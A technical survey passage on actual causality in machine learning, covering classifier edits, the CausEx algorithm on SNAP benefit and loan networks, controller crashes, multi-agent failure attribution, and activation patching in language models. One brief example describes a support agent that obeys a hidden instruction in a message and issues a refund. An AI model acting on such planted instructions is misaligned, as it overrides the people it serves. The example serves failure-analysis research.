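Other methods use a second AI model to generate a realistic image of disease. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that the result may reflect the generator as much as the classifier. They compared their method with two generators on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions that the classifiers had labelled negative. An edit counted as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. When that distance was fairly small, their method, using complete explanations, succeeded for 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images, and did better than either generator. At larger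 distances, the generators had more successes on the skin images, but often by changing the picture almost beyond recognition.

The edits are meant for auditing a classifier, and they need not look like real disease. If a change that no doctor would call a tumour is enough to produce the label "tumour", the classifier has a weakness. In one case, the classifier had missed a real tumour in the scan, and a small edit was enough to change its label. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find such images useful.

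If a successful edit changes no unnecessary pixels, the changed pixels also form a minimal change set, and so are an actual cause of the label "no tumour". The method's edits come close to such sets, but it does not guarantee that they are minimal. A scan has one of these causes wherever an edit could produce a tumour, and each concerns only its own small area. A clinician can learn from the edit how near the classifier was to a different answer at that spot, but gets no assurance about the rest of the brain. To provide that, Chockler and Halpern's explanation would have to cover every likely site.

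## Households flagged for a benefits review: causes when inputs depend on each other

While covering one pixel of a photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged, some entries in records about people follow from others. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) studies a case of such dependence from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance scheme in the United States.

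The US Department of Agriculture measures how often states get SNAP cases wrong, and states whose error rates stay high face financial penalties. Checking a case takes a full reinvestigation, so officials review only a small sample. To help them choose which cases to review, Strobel and colleagues trained a neural network on the records of 30,639 households. Its inputs are 20 yes/no facts about a household, and its output estimates how likely a review is to find an error. The network flags the household if the output crosses 0.5. A caseworker should be able to learn from the explanation why the household was flagged.

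### An input that follows from other inputs

Ten of the 20 inputs are basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member. The other ten follow from these by equations taken from the federal regulation on who qualifies. Two of them are

ElderlyOrDisabled = Elderly ∨ Disabled

Eligible = CategoricallyEligible ∨ IncomeAndAssetEligible

A household is categorically eligible if, for example, every member receives Supplemental Security Income, a federal cash benefit. Other households have to pass tests of income and assets.

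For a household in which every member receives that benefit, a method that treats the inputs as independent can change Eligible to "no" and leave the other 19 inputs alone. The result is contradictory, because the household meets the conditions for eligibility but is not eligible. Billy's rock missing the bottle with nothing in its way would be surprising but not contradictory.

When an intervention changes a basic fact, a causal model avoids the contradiction because its equations update everything that follows from that fact. But the model also allows an intervention that sets Eligible directly and overrides its equation. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a similar problem with the hours in a day. Someone's hours of work, exercise and everything else must add up to 24, so nobody can change their hours of work without changing something else. The paper treats constraints that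 are true by definition as outside the usual causal framework.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds. An ordinary causal model lets someone set all three values to numbers that don't add up, and the paper extends causal models to rule this out. The SNAP study uses an ordinary causal model, so Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a cause may include "eligible", which a caseworker could not change without changing the facts behind it.

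### A loan example with five inputs

The paper uses the example of a bank to explain its algorithm, CausEx. The bank's network scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more is classed as high risk. One applicant, who scores 0.66, has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure, meaning debt with nothing to back it.

Normally, high expenses without a high income lead to negative cashflow, and negative cashflow without a guarantor leads to unsecured exposure. Background factors can reverse these rules, and for this applicant they have reversed both. With 1 for high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and having a guarantor, her equations are

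Expenses = Income

Cashflow = ¬(Expenses ∧ ¬Income)

Exposure = ¬(Cashflow ∧ ¬Guarantor)

To test a candidate cause, CausEx sets it to its opposite value, with or without a witness.

| Change | What follows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.66 |
| Expenses set to 0 | Nothing else changes | 0.41 |
| Cashflow set to 0 | Exposure becomes 1 | Still high risk |
| Cashflow set to 0, Exposure held at 0 | Nothing else changes | Low risk |

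High expenses are therefore a cause with an empty witness. Negative cashflow is a cause only when unsecured exposure is held fixed as the witness, because removing the negative cashflow would otherwise create an exposure that keeps the score high. No change to her income, exposure or guarantor, alone or in combination, lowers the score enough, so high expenses and negative cashflow are the only causes.

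Treating the inputs as independent would give the same two causes here, but not for a second applicant in the paper, who has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. Under the equations linking his inputs, a high income would remove the high expenses, so his low income is a cause by itself. Without the equations, no single change is enough to alter the decision, and the causes are three pairs: income with expenses, income with exposure, and expenses with exposure. The first two pairs are larger than necessary, because under the equations changing income alone is enough.

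### Bounds in place of separate tests

In an exhaustive search, each variable can be part of the cause, part of the witness, or free to follow its equation. That gives 3⁵ − 2⁵ = 211 combinations for five variables (the subtraction removes those with no cause), about 3.5 billion for 20, and 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28. CausEx tests many of them at once:

1. It takes the candidate causes in order of size and skips any that contains a cause it has already found.
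2. For each candidate, it leaves open whether the other variables follow their equations or stay at their actual values. A variable that could end up as either 0 or 1 gets the whole interval from 0 to 1.
3. It passes these intervals through the causal model and then through the network, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the score.
4. If both bounds are at least 0.5, no witness in the group works, so CausEx discards the group. If both are below 0.5, every witness in the group works, and it keeps the smallest.
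5. If the bounds lie on either side of 0.5, it settles the role of one more variable, which splits the group in two, and repeats the calculation for each half.

Each unit in the network adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, where b is 1 and a can be anything from 0 to 1. The total lies between −2 and 0, so the unit outputs 0 for every value of a. This one calculation replaces a separate check for each value, and the number of checks avoided grows quickly as more variables are allowed to vary.

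The bounds can be wider than the true range because they combine extreme values that cannot occur together. When CausEx gives the first loan applicant a guarantor, the bounds are 0.35 and 0.83, so some witness might work. After it splits the group by the role of Exposure, it finds that both halves are high risk. Loose bounds therefore slow the search but don't make the answer wrong. Strobel and colleagues prove that CausEx finds every cause, each with a smallest witness, and it agreed with exhaustive search on every test that both completed. In the worst case it would be slower than exhaustive search, since it can visit about twice as many combinations and each takes longer to process. It is faster only when it can discard large groups early.

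### Twenty-three causes or fifty

The flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles, because many households give the same 20 answers. The researchers ran four methods on all 11, with a limit of 180 seconds each. The rival methods included the heuristic search by Reyd and colleagues and a method by Ibrahim and Pretschner that turns the definition into an integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

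| Method | Median time (seconds) | Profiles that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| CausEx | 4.6 | 0 of 11 |
| Exhaustive search | 43.2 | 0 of 11 |
| Integer program | 122.5 | 3 of 11 |
| Heuristic search | 180 (the limit) | 10 of 11 |

CausEx found a median of 23 causes per profile, and about a third of all the causes were single facts. When the researchers removed the equations and treated all 20 inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They then tested the 1,118 causes found without equations by making the same changes and letting the derived inputs follow their equations. The household stayed flagged for 14.9% of these causes, which the paper calls spurious. Separately, 14.8% of the 1,118 exactly matched a cause from the full model.

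These percentages come from one network and very few profiles, and a single profile supplied 475 of the 1,118 causes. A larger test used randomly generated causal models and networks trained on inputs from them. In that test, treating inputs as independent produced 59% more causes and recovered only a third of the true ones. Only 5% of the causes it found were spurious, far fewer than in the first test. About 74% did change the output but included more inputs than necessary, like the second loan applicant's pairs.

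The SNAP network is weak. It was right about 62.8% of the test households, compared with 60.3% for always giving the more common answer and 62.0% for a much simpler statistical model. Strobel and colleagues point out that this does not affect the comparison of running times. But it does make the explanations less useful, because the reason this network flagged a household is little evidence of whether the case contains an error.

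### Is a spurious cause false?

The test for spurious causes is stricter than the paper's definition of cause because it does not allow a witness. The first loan applicant's negative cashflow would fail the test, since she stays high risk when exposure follows its equation. Yet CausEx correctly reports her negative cashflow as a cause.

The same reasoning applies to all 1,118 causes. Each is a set of inputs, and changing them removes the flag if all the other inputs keep their actual values. In the full causal model, a witness can hold those other inputs at their actual values, so the network receives the same 20 answers. Each set therefore meets condition AC2 in the full model too, and can fail only minimality. This means each "spurious" cause is an actual cause or contains one.

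It is also true of the network. Anyone who can run the network can check whether changing Eligible alone takes the score below 0.5. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) calls this kind of change an intervention on a feature, as distinct from one on the real-world variable behind it. The result would matter if a software fault had stored the wrong value for Eligible, like the clerk's typing error in the loan example, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what could have been different about the household.

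The equations alone do not settle that second question, because both the cause and the witness may include derived inputs. CausEx can limit the candidate causes to chosen variables, but the others may still serve as witnesses. A stricter method would allow only the ten basic facts in either role and always compute the other inputs from them. No equation connects those ten facts, so the causes would be minimal change sets. Exhaustive search would be easy, with only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try. The drawback is that some explanations would be longer, because "categorically eligible" can summarise several basic facts.

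Even the basic facts can contradict each other. One input records whether a household's assets are at most $2,750, and another records whether they are at most $4,250. No equation links the two, so the model allows a household whose assets are both at most $2,750 and more than $4,250.

### How the cost grows

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under his modified definition is NP-complete. One run of the causal model can check a proposed witness and alternative value, but a method that found witnesses quickly in every model would prove that P = NP. For a set of several facts, one must also show that no smaller part of the set would suffice, which makes the problem complete for a somewhat harder class, D₁ᴾ. Deciding causation under the 2005 definition is harder still, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* places that problem in D₂ᴾ. The SNAP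 paper's appendix mistakenly gives this result for the modified definition.

Causes are much easier to check in some models, such as fault trees, which are diagrams that show how component failures combine to make a system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) shows that, under the modified definition, a cause in such a tree can be checked in polynomial time. If a tree has only "and" and "or" gates, no search for a witness is needed, because preventing one failure can never produce another, and so holding the other failures in place never helps to save the system. A neural network usually has negative as well as positive weights, so this shortcut is not available.

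On the randomly generated models, CausEx completed every run with up to 28 variables, and the median time at 28 was 34.5 seconds. It completed no runs with 34 variables. Exhaustive search managed 20 variables. The size of the network made little difference, even when it grew from 96 units to 8,160. Limiting the search to causes of at most eight facts allowed almost all runs to finish with up to 38 variables, but it would have missed about 40% of the causes in the unrestricted tests. Few people could use a cause with more than eight facts, however.

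The algorithm of Woydt and colleagues, published in November 2026, also lists every cause, and it allows variables with more than two values. It starts from the opposite outcome and works backwards to find all combinations of values that would produce it. Storing these combinations takes so much memory that tests on a 32-gigabyte machine succeeded with 15 variables but ran out with 16. Each further yes/no variable doubles the number of combinations. The paper presents the algorithm as the first complete method, although CausEx had already listed every cause for yes/no variables in August.

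Reyd and colleagues accept approximate answers. Their basic method builds up interventions one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. A second version first searches the direct inputs of the outcome, then the inputs of any causes it finds there, and so on. In a model with over 100 variables, in which ten attackers try to steal a computer's master key, this version found every cause in about 1.2 seconds.

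That result differs from the heuristic search's failure on SNAP because the two models have different structures. Most variables in the attacker model have only a few direct inputs, so the second version can divide the problem into small parts. The SNAP network takes all 20 variables as input at once, so the first part contains the whole problem. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to the amount of computation needed unless one also knows how they are connected.

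*Differentiable Causal Search* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) replaces the yes/no conditions of the definition with continuous scores, so a computer can improve a candidate cause in small steps. On synthetic models, this method was at least 60 times faster, with an average error of about 5%.

### Where the equations come from

All of these methods need someone to supply the causal model, or at least a way to find out what an intervention would do. SNAP is unusually favourable because a published regulation states the rules. Even so, the model leaves out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household, so its value for "eligible" can differ from what a caseworker decided. It also records amounts of money only as yes or no, so it treats a household one dollar over the asset limit the same as one far above it. CausEx's guarantees do not cover continuous amounts, which would allow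 infinitely many alternative values.

In most other settings, the equations must come from experts or from data, and both can be wrong. Reyd and colleagues used 300 small random models to test the effect of mistakes in the diagram of which variables affect which. When they added one false link per variable, their exact algorithm still found all the causes in every model, with a little under twice the computation. When they removed up to one true link per variable, it got the full list right in only 40% of the models, and removing up to two reduced this to 14%. When it is unclear whether a link exists, including it is therefore safer than leaving it out.

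But that experiment changed only the diagram that guided the search and left the equations correct. A wrong equation can change the answer without any visible error. For the first loan applicant, the background factor reversed the usual rule, so removing her negative cashflow would have created an unsecured exposure. Suppose the factor had instead ruled out unsecured exposure, perhaps because she has a valuable house as security. Her record would be the same, but negative cashflow would then be a but-for cause, with no need for a witness. An exact algorithm would return the correct causes for whichever equation it was given, and nobody could tell from her record which equation was right.

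## A controller that failed: causes spread over a sequence of actions

The SNAP network makes one calculation per household, but a self-driving car's controller makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) studies crashes by a simulated car on a curved track with round obstacles. A laser sensor scans the area around the car, and a neural network uses the scans and the current steering angle to control acceleration and steering. The network has to get the car to the end of the track, and any collision counts as a failure.

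Each variable represents an obstacle, rather than a scan or steering command at a particular moment. Its value is 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if the researchers remove it, much like the pixels in ReX. The shape of the track stays the same. An explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that produces the same crash when the others are removed. It cannot include obstacles that the car had not yet detected when it crashed.

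What should count as the same crash is not obvious. In one run with four obstacles, the car crashes before it detects the third and fourth. Without the second obstacle it still crashes, but in a different way, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original accident. But if crashes counted as the same only when the car followed exactly the same path, almost any change would produce a different outcome. Elimelech and colleagues suggest treating two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle.

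### Searching for the obstacles that mattered

The simplest method tries every combination of the obstacles the car detected. A faster one uses responsibility to decide what to try first:

1. It removes random groups of obstacles and records each group whose removal changes the crash.
2. It discards any group that contains a smaller recorded group. An obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group that contains it.
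3. It starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
4. It tries every subset of those obstacles to find the smallest one that is enough.

The groups left after step 2 approximate the actual causes of the crash, because the obstacle variables do not affect each other. The final explanation is a sufficient set and, as with ReX, need not be an actual cause. Elimelech and colleagues accept that sets whose removal prevents the failure may explain it better, and leave studying them to future work.

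They tested both methods on 32 crashes. The table gives the median number of simulated drives per explanation, including the random removals in step 1.

| Obstacles on the track | Every combination | Guided, 100 random removals | Guided, 200 random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

The guided search found a smallest explanation every time, usually with two or three obstacles. Without step 4, the median explanation had between 5 and 9.5 obstacles. The paper concludes that the guided search takes less effort, but with 200 removals it does so only when there are 12 or more obstacles. Six obstacles have only 64 combinations, so testing them all takes less effort than sampling 200 times. The experiment had no comparison that added obstacles in random order, so we can't tell how much the responsibility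 ranking helped.

### An early error with a second one behind it

This model has no variables for time, so it cannot identify the moment when the controller went wrong. To do that, the variables have to include the controller's actions. Suppose the left lane of a road is blocked, and a faulty controller enters it at the first chance. It has one chance at step 1 and another at step 2, and any crash happens at step 3. L1 and L2 stand for entering the lane at each step, and C for the crash. The context sets L1 to 1, and the other equations are

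L2 = ¬L1

C = L1 ∨ L2

| Case | L1 | L2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 1 corrected | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 1 corrected, L2 held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The error at step 1 is not a but-for cause, because the controller would have made the same error at step 2. The step 1 error is still an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, with L2 as the witness, just as Suzy's throw was. But this controller would never produce the drive in the third row. If an engineer corrected only step 1, the car would still crash, so the engineer should look for the fault behind both steps.

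A later action can also hide an earlier error. If the controller enters the blocked lane but swerves back in time, there is no crash to explain, although the same error might be fatal in heavier traffic.

### Should a later action stay fixed?

The three-step drive has the same form as a story about a persistent poisoner in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022). These processes are a standard model of several agents who act in turn or together, each with only partial information. Triantafyllou and colleagues agree that the first poisoning is the cause, but they object to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition because of a second story.

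A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The antidote would have worked only in the same drink as the poison. If we keep the poison in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim survives, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. Yet the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote, so the bodyguard could not have saved the victim.

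Their own definition (Definition 3.7) works in three steps:

1. Find a minimal set of actions such that setting all of them to suitable values would have changed the outcome.
2. Compare what each agent knew when it acted in the changed run with what it knew in the actual one.
3. Actions that an agent took with the same information form the cause, and the rest form the witness.

In the three-step drive, both L1 and L2 have to be set to 0. At step 1 the controller has the same information as before, but at step 2 it is in a different lane. L1 is therefore the cause and L2 is the witness. In the other story, moving the poison to the water is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action does not count.

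These verdicts are sensible, but the definition does not rule out impossible runs, since it still relies on the third row of the table. It excludes the bodyguard only because the cause and witness together must be minimal. It also lets the witness contain actions that nobody took, which Halpern's 2015 definition forbids.

### Dividing responsibility within a team

Triantafyllou and colleagues also adapt the Chockler-Halpern responsibility measure to agents. For each cause, they divide the number of the agent's actions in it by the total number of actions in the cause and its witness. The agent's responsibility is the highest of these ratios. The faulty controller scores 1/2, because its cause and witness contain one action each. A controller with only one chance to enter the blocked lane would score 1, so a controller that is ready to repeat its error gets a lower score.

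To avoid this, they exclude the agent's own actions in the witness from the total, so both controllers score 1. They also take a weighted average over causes instead of the highest figure, because an agent involved in many causes had more influence on the outcome.

The researchers tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games in which two pairs of players bid for prizes, looking for the causes of one pair's failure to win. In at least half of the six-round games, where that pair took 12 actions, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counted two or more of those actions as parts of causes when Definition 3.7 would put them in a witness. Reclassifying those actions changed the players' responsibility by a combined 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the measure. Because the researchers used their own definition as the standard, these results show that the choice of definition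 matters but don't establish that the new one is right.

In one five-round draw, the partners' shares of responsibility depended heavily on the weights. There were 19 ways to combine a cause with a witness and alternative actions. One partner had most of the responsibility under the simpler measures, but the other's share grew as the measures took more detail into account. One such detail is that the second partner could have won the game with any of three other cards in the first round, and the first partner with only two. A follow-up, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), replaced the exhaustive search with a method that explores promising actions first.

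### Why one action, and why not saliency?

Saliency scores are feature attribution applied to a controller's inputs at one moment. They can explain the action at that moment, but an earlier action may have led to the failure. In the three-step drive, the controller stays put at step 2 because it is already in the left lane. The lane input would correctly get a high score, but that would not reveal the error at step 1. On the obstacle track, by the time the car hits an obstacle, an earlier one that made it swerve may be behind it and out of the sensor's view.

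A causal analysis of a single action can also include causes other than the inputs. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) applies the 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition to a planning agent, which chooses actions by calculating their expected rewards. The variables can be facts about the current state, rewards, probabilities of moving from one state to another, or the values of future states.

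In one test, a simulated robot in a grid turned left instead of heading for the nearer of two goals, because it would have broken down on the way there. The causes of the turn were the two steps the robot had left before a breakdown (responsibility 0.85), its position (0.68) and the ordinary terrain (0.60). In another test, repairs earned a small reward, and only one of the four goals' rewards was a cause of the robot's move. The robot planned to repair itself over and over and never reach two of the goals. This revealed that the objective was badly designed, which saliency scores for the robot's position or terrain would not have shown.

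Nashed and colleagues then asked 189 people to rank explanations of a simulated car's actions on a motorway. One rival method, like saliency, changed each input and measured the effect, in this case on expected reward. Its explanation for a move to the right was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. People preferred the causal explanation, but it also gave them more information. They ranked the rival above causal explanations based on rewards or probabilities, so the kind of information mattered as well as the method. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict or correct the car's behaviour.

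### Which step made a team of language models fail?

Teams of language-model agents can take dozens or hundreds of steps before they fail. *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive error, the earliest step whose correction alone would have made the run succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that language models initially achieved a best accuracy of about 14% at finding this step from the transcript.

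Later mistakes often look worse than the one that led to them. In one *Who&When* run, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant web page, and the agent then tries several times to recover and fails. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". Their method, SOAP, uses a language model's internal activity to score how unusual each step is. It then passes some of a later step's score back to the earlier steps that the model attended to when processing it.

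The table gives the percentage of failing steps that four methods identified in their tests. TraceElephant is a newer benchmark.

| Method and language model | *Who&When*, generated teams | *Who&When*, hand-built teams | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once, GPT-4o | 14.8 | 6.9 | 16.3 | 5.8 |
| CHIEF, GPT-4o | 25.9 | 14.9 | 14.0 | 8.7 |
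| ErrorProbe, GPT-4o | 38.6 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| SOAP, Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 34.5 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

GPT-4o is old and Qwen3.5-9B is small, so these figures don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. None of the methods re-runs the agents to test its answer. CHIEF, from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), has a stage called counterfactual attribution, but that stage only has a language model reason about the transcript.

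Benchmarks can also define the failing step differently. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. Suppose an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 but could still have recovered until step 30. TraceElephant would place the error at step 30, while a benchmark that looks for a step whose correction would have saved the run could place it at step 12. A developer can use step 12 to prevent the error and step 30 to improve recovery from it.

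### Re-running the agents

Researchers can test a suspected cause by changing that step and letting the agents continue from there. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that obeys a hidden instruction in a message and issues a refund. His method keeps the steps before a chosen one, then has the agent redo that decision and continue, many times over, to see how often the bad outcome recurs. An early, harmless step can appear to matter because redoing it gives the agent another chance at every later decision. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome.

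This rule can miss preemption. Suppose the faulty controller enters the blocked lane with probability 0.9 at each chance, and did so at step 1. If it decides again at step 1, the probability of a crash is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. The effect is only 0.01, which is too small to detect in 100 runs. Holding L2 at 0 and correcting step 1 reduces the probability of a crash to 0.

Shah also uses Shapley values to divide the blame between steps that cause a failure together. In a simulated failure that needed two errors, the errors received values of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the true values. But in the controller example, the values would be only 0.055 for step 1 and −0.045 for step 2, because they are measured against what the same faulty controller usually does. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models where the causes were known.

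*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests a step by replacing it with a corrected version. The step gets a "causal responsibility score" of 1 if any of three corrections turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise. Halpern and Pearl's work inspired the score, but it is a but-for test without a witness. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs by single agents (42.7%), but 354 of these repairs were only predicted to work, not confirmed by a re-run. On the programming tasks, where the repaired code did run, it fixed 41% of failures. Asking the language model to improve its answer fixed 80%, though with larger changes. A successful repair is also weak evidence about the original error, because a correction that supplies the right answer could rescue a run at almost any step.

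Replay can also produce test cases with known causes. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by repeating the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. *AgenTracer* (2025) used inserted errors and corrected failures to train a small model, which beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on *Who&When* by up to 18.18%. But an inserted error that turns success into failure is always a but-for cause, so such cases don't test whether a method can recognise preemption.

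A replay that looks accurate may not reproduce the original situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states partway through tasks whose tools failed at random, then restored each state several times. The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When that position was also restored, all 24 matched the original run.

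In causal-model terms, the replays had been running in the wrong context. The final results were the same every time, and a fixed program rather than a language model chose the actions, so the experiment does not measure how often such errors would lead to blaming the wrong step. Exact replay may be impossible for a language model on a company's servers, where the same request can produce different outputs. In that case, researchers can compare many re-runs with and without a change, as Shah does. This comparison measures how a step affects the chance of failure, but whether the step was an actual cause depends on what would have happened in the original run if the step had been changed and the random events had stayed the same.

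## One answer from a language model: causes among its components and in its written reasoning

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw then picks one, usually one with a high score. The same text always produces the same scores, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat the scoring computation as a deterministic causal model. The prompt is the context, and the activity of the network's components supplies the other variables. Researchers who study these components have complete equations, which lenders and benefits offices lack, and they can set any variable and rerun the rest.

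### Patching as a but-for test

Researchers commonly use two methods to test whether a component affected a model's answer. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero or with its average. In activation patching, they replace it with the output the component produces on a different prompt. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Researchers record one component's output on "The managers" and insert it when the model runs on "The manager". If the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are", the component affected the choice.

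Both methods are but-for tests. They give one variable an alternative value and let all later variables follow their equations, with no witness. The result is usually a change in the margin, the score of the right word minus the score of a wrong one.

Mueller argues that researchers who use these methods have adopted the but-for idea of causation along with its known weaknesses. One weakness is overdetermination. If either of two neurons is enough to raise a third neuron's activation close to its maximum, removing only one of them changes little, so a search that tests one neuron at a time misses both.

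The direction of patching matters here, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). Noising runs the original prompt and inserts one component's activity from the other prompt, as in Mueller's example. Denoising runs the other prompt and inserts the component's original activity. Suppose that component C is active when either A or B is, and that A and B are active only on the original prompt. Noising A leaves C active because B is still active, but denoising A is enough to activate C. If C instead needs both A and B, noising A deactivates C, but denoising A alone does not activate it.

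Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how the two tests are related. Let O and P be the outputs of the unaltered runs on the original and the other prompt, N the output after noising A, and D the output after denoising it. Then

Effect of noising = O − N

Effect of denoising = D − P

Interaction = O − N − D + P

so the effect of noising is always the effect of denoising plus the interaction. For the two versions of C, this gives

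| | O | N | D | P | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

These have the same causal structures as the two match fires, and the two tests together distinguish them. But only noising starts from what actually happened. Denoising finds what is enough to produce the output in a different context, much as ReX does when it uncovers pixels in a masked image. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take their formulas from causal mediation analysis, a statistical theory of effects that pass through intermediate variables, not from the literature on actual causes.

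The other weakness Mueller discusses is that the last event in a chain may not depend on the first, even when each event depends on the one before it. In the office fire, the building's survival depended on the sprinklers and the sprinklers depended on the fire, but the building would have survived without a fire.

Mueller expects such chains to be common in neural networks. A method that keeps only components that affect the final output can therefore miss the steps that produced an important intermediate result. An earlier study of a small model, Pythia-70M, had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but not what activated it. Mueller treated the feature's activity as the outcome and found the missing steps: features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. This shows what caused the feature's activity, but not whether the same steps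 also caused the model's answer.

### When a backup takes over

The standard example of preemption in a language model comes from GPT-2 Small, an early model with 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier words to later ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues studied how the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to copy it.

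*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures this. In the intact network, "Mary" has an average margin of 2.57 over the other name. Removing the three main name movers lowers it only to 2.29, so they hardly matter by the but-for test. Removing them together with the eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Researchers call this self-repair, and it is not limited to one small model. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda measured individual attention heads in several models and found that other components compensate, though incompletely, for the loss of many heads in later layers.

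Mueller identifies backup heads as a case of preemption. In the simplest model, either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the answer, but B is active only if A is inactive. The equations have the same form as those for the controller with two chances to enter the blocked lane. Removing A doesn't change the answer, because B takes over. But B was in fact inactive, and if we hold it inactive as the witness, the answer depends on A. So A is an actual cause. B's inactivity is not, because with A active the model outputs "Mary" whether or not B is active.

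Mueller cites Halpern's 2016 book when discussing chains of dependence, but his remedies do not include a witness. He recommends testing sets of components and patching in both directions, which means injecting activity into inactive components as well as removing it from active ones. He also writes that simple ablation would find the main head and miss the backup, but in the toy model it finds neither. Simple ablation can find the main heads in GPT-2 Small only because the repair is incomplete and leaves a loss of 0.28.

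He is right that a description of the whole mechanism should include the backup. But an explanation of this one answer should leave it out, because the backup did not produce the answer, just as Billy's throw did not break the bottle.

Gong and colleagues ran an experiment very similar to removing A while holding B silent, although they do not present it as a test of actual causation. After removing the three name movers, they froze the eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact network. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers the margin by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by about 0.85 if they cannot.

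That still leaves a margin of about 1.72, so on average the model would still score "Mary" higher than "John". This witness does not make the three heads an actual cause of "Mary" scoring higher. Freezing a different set of eight heads, which Gong and colleagues' own method selected, reduced the margin by 0.90, which is also too little to reverse the order. But these figures are averages over many prompts, and an actual cause concerns a single prompt. The same test could change the answer on a prompt where "Mary" starts with a small margin.

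Their method finds backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. The measurement without the name movers is necessary because a completely silent backup looks the same as an irrelevant head in the intact network. Given one known backup and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result is specific to the name movers.

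The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The growth in effect agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

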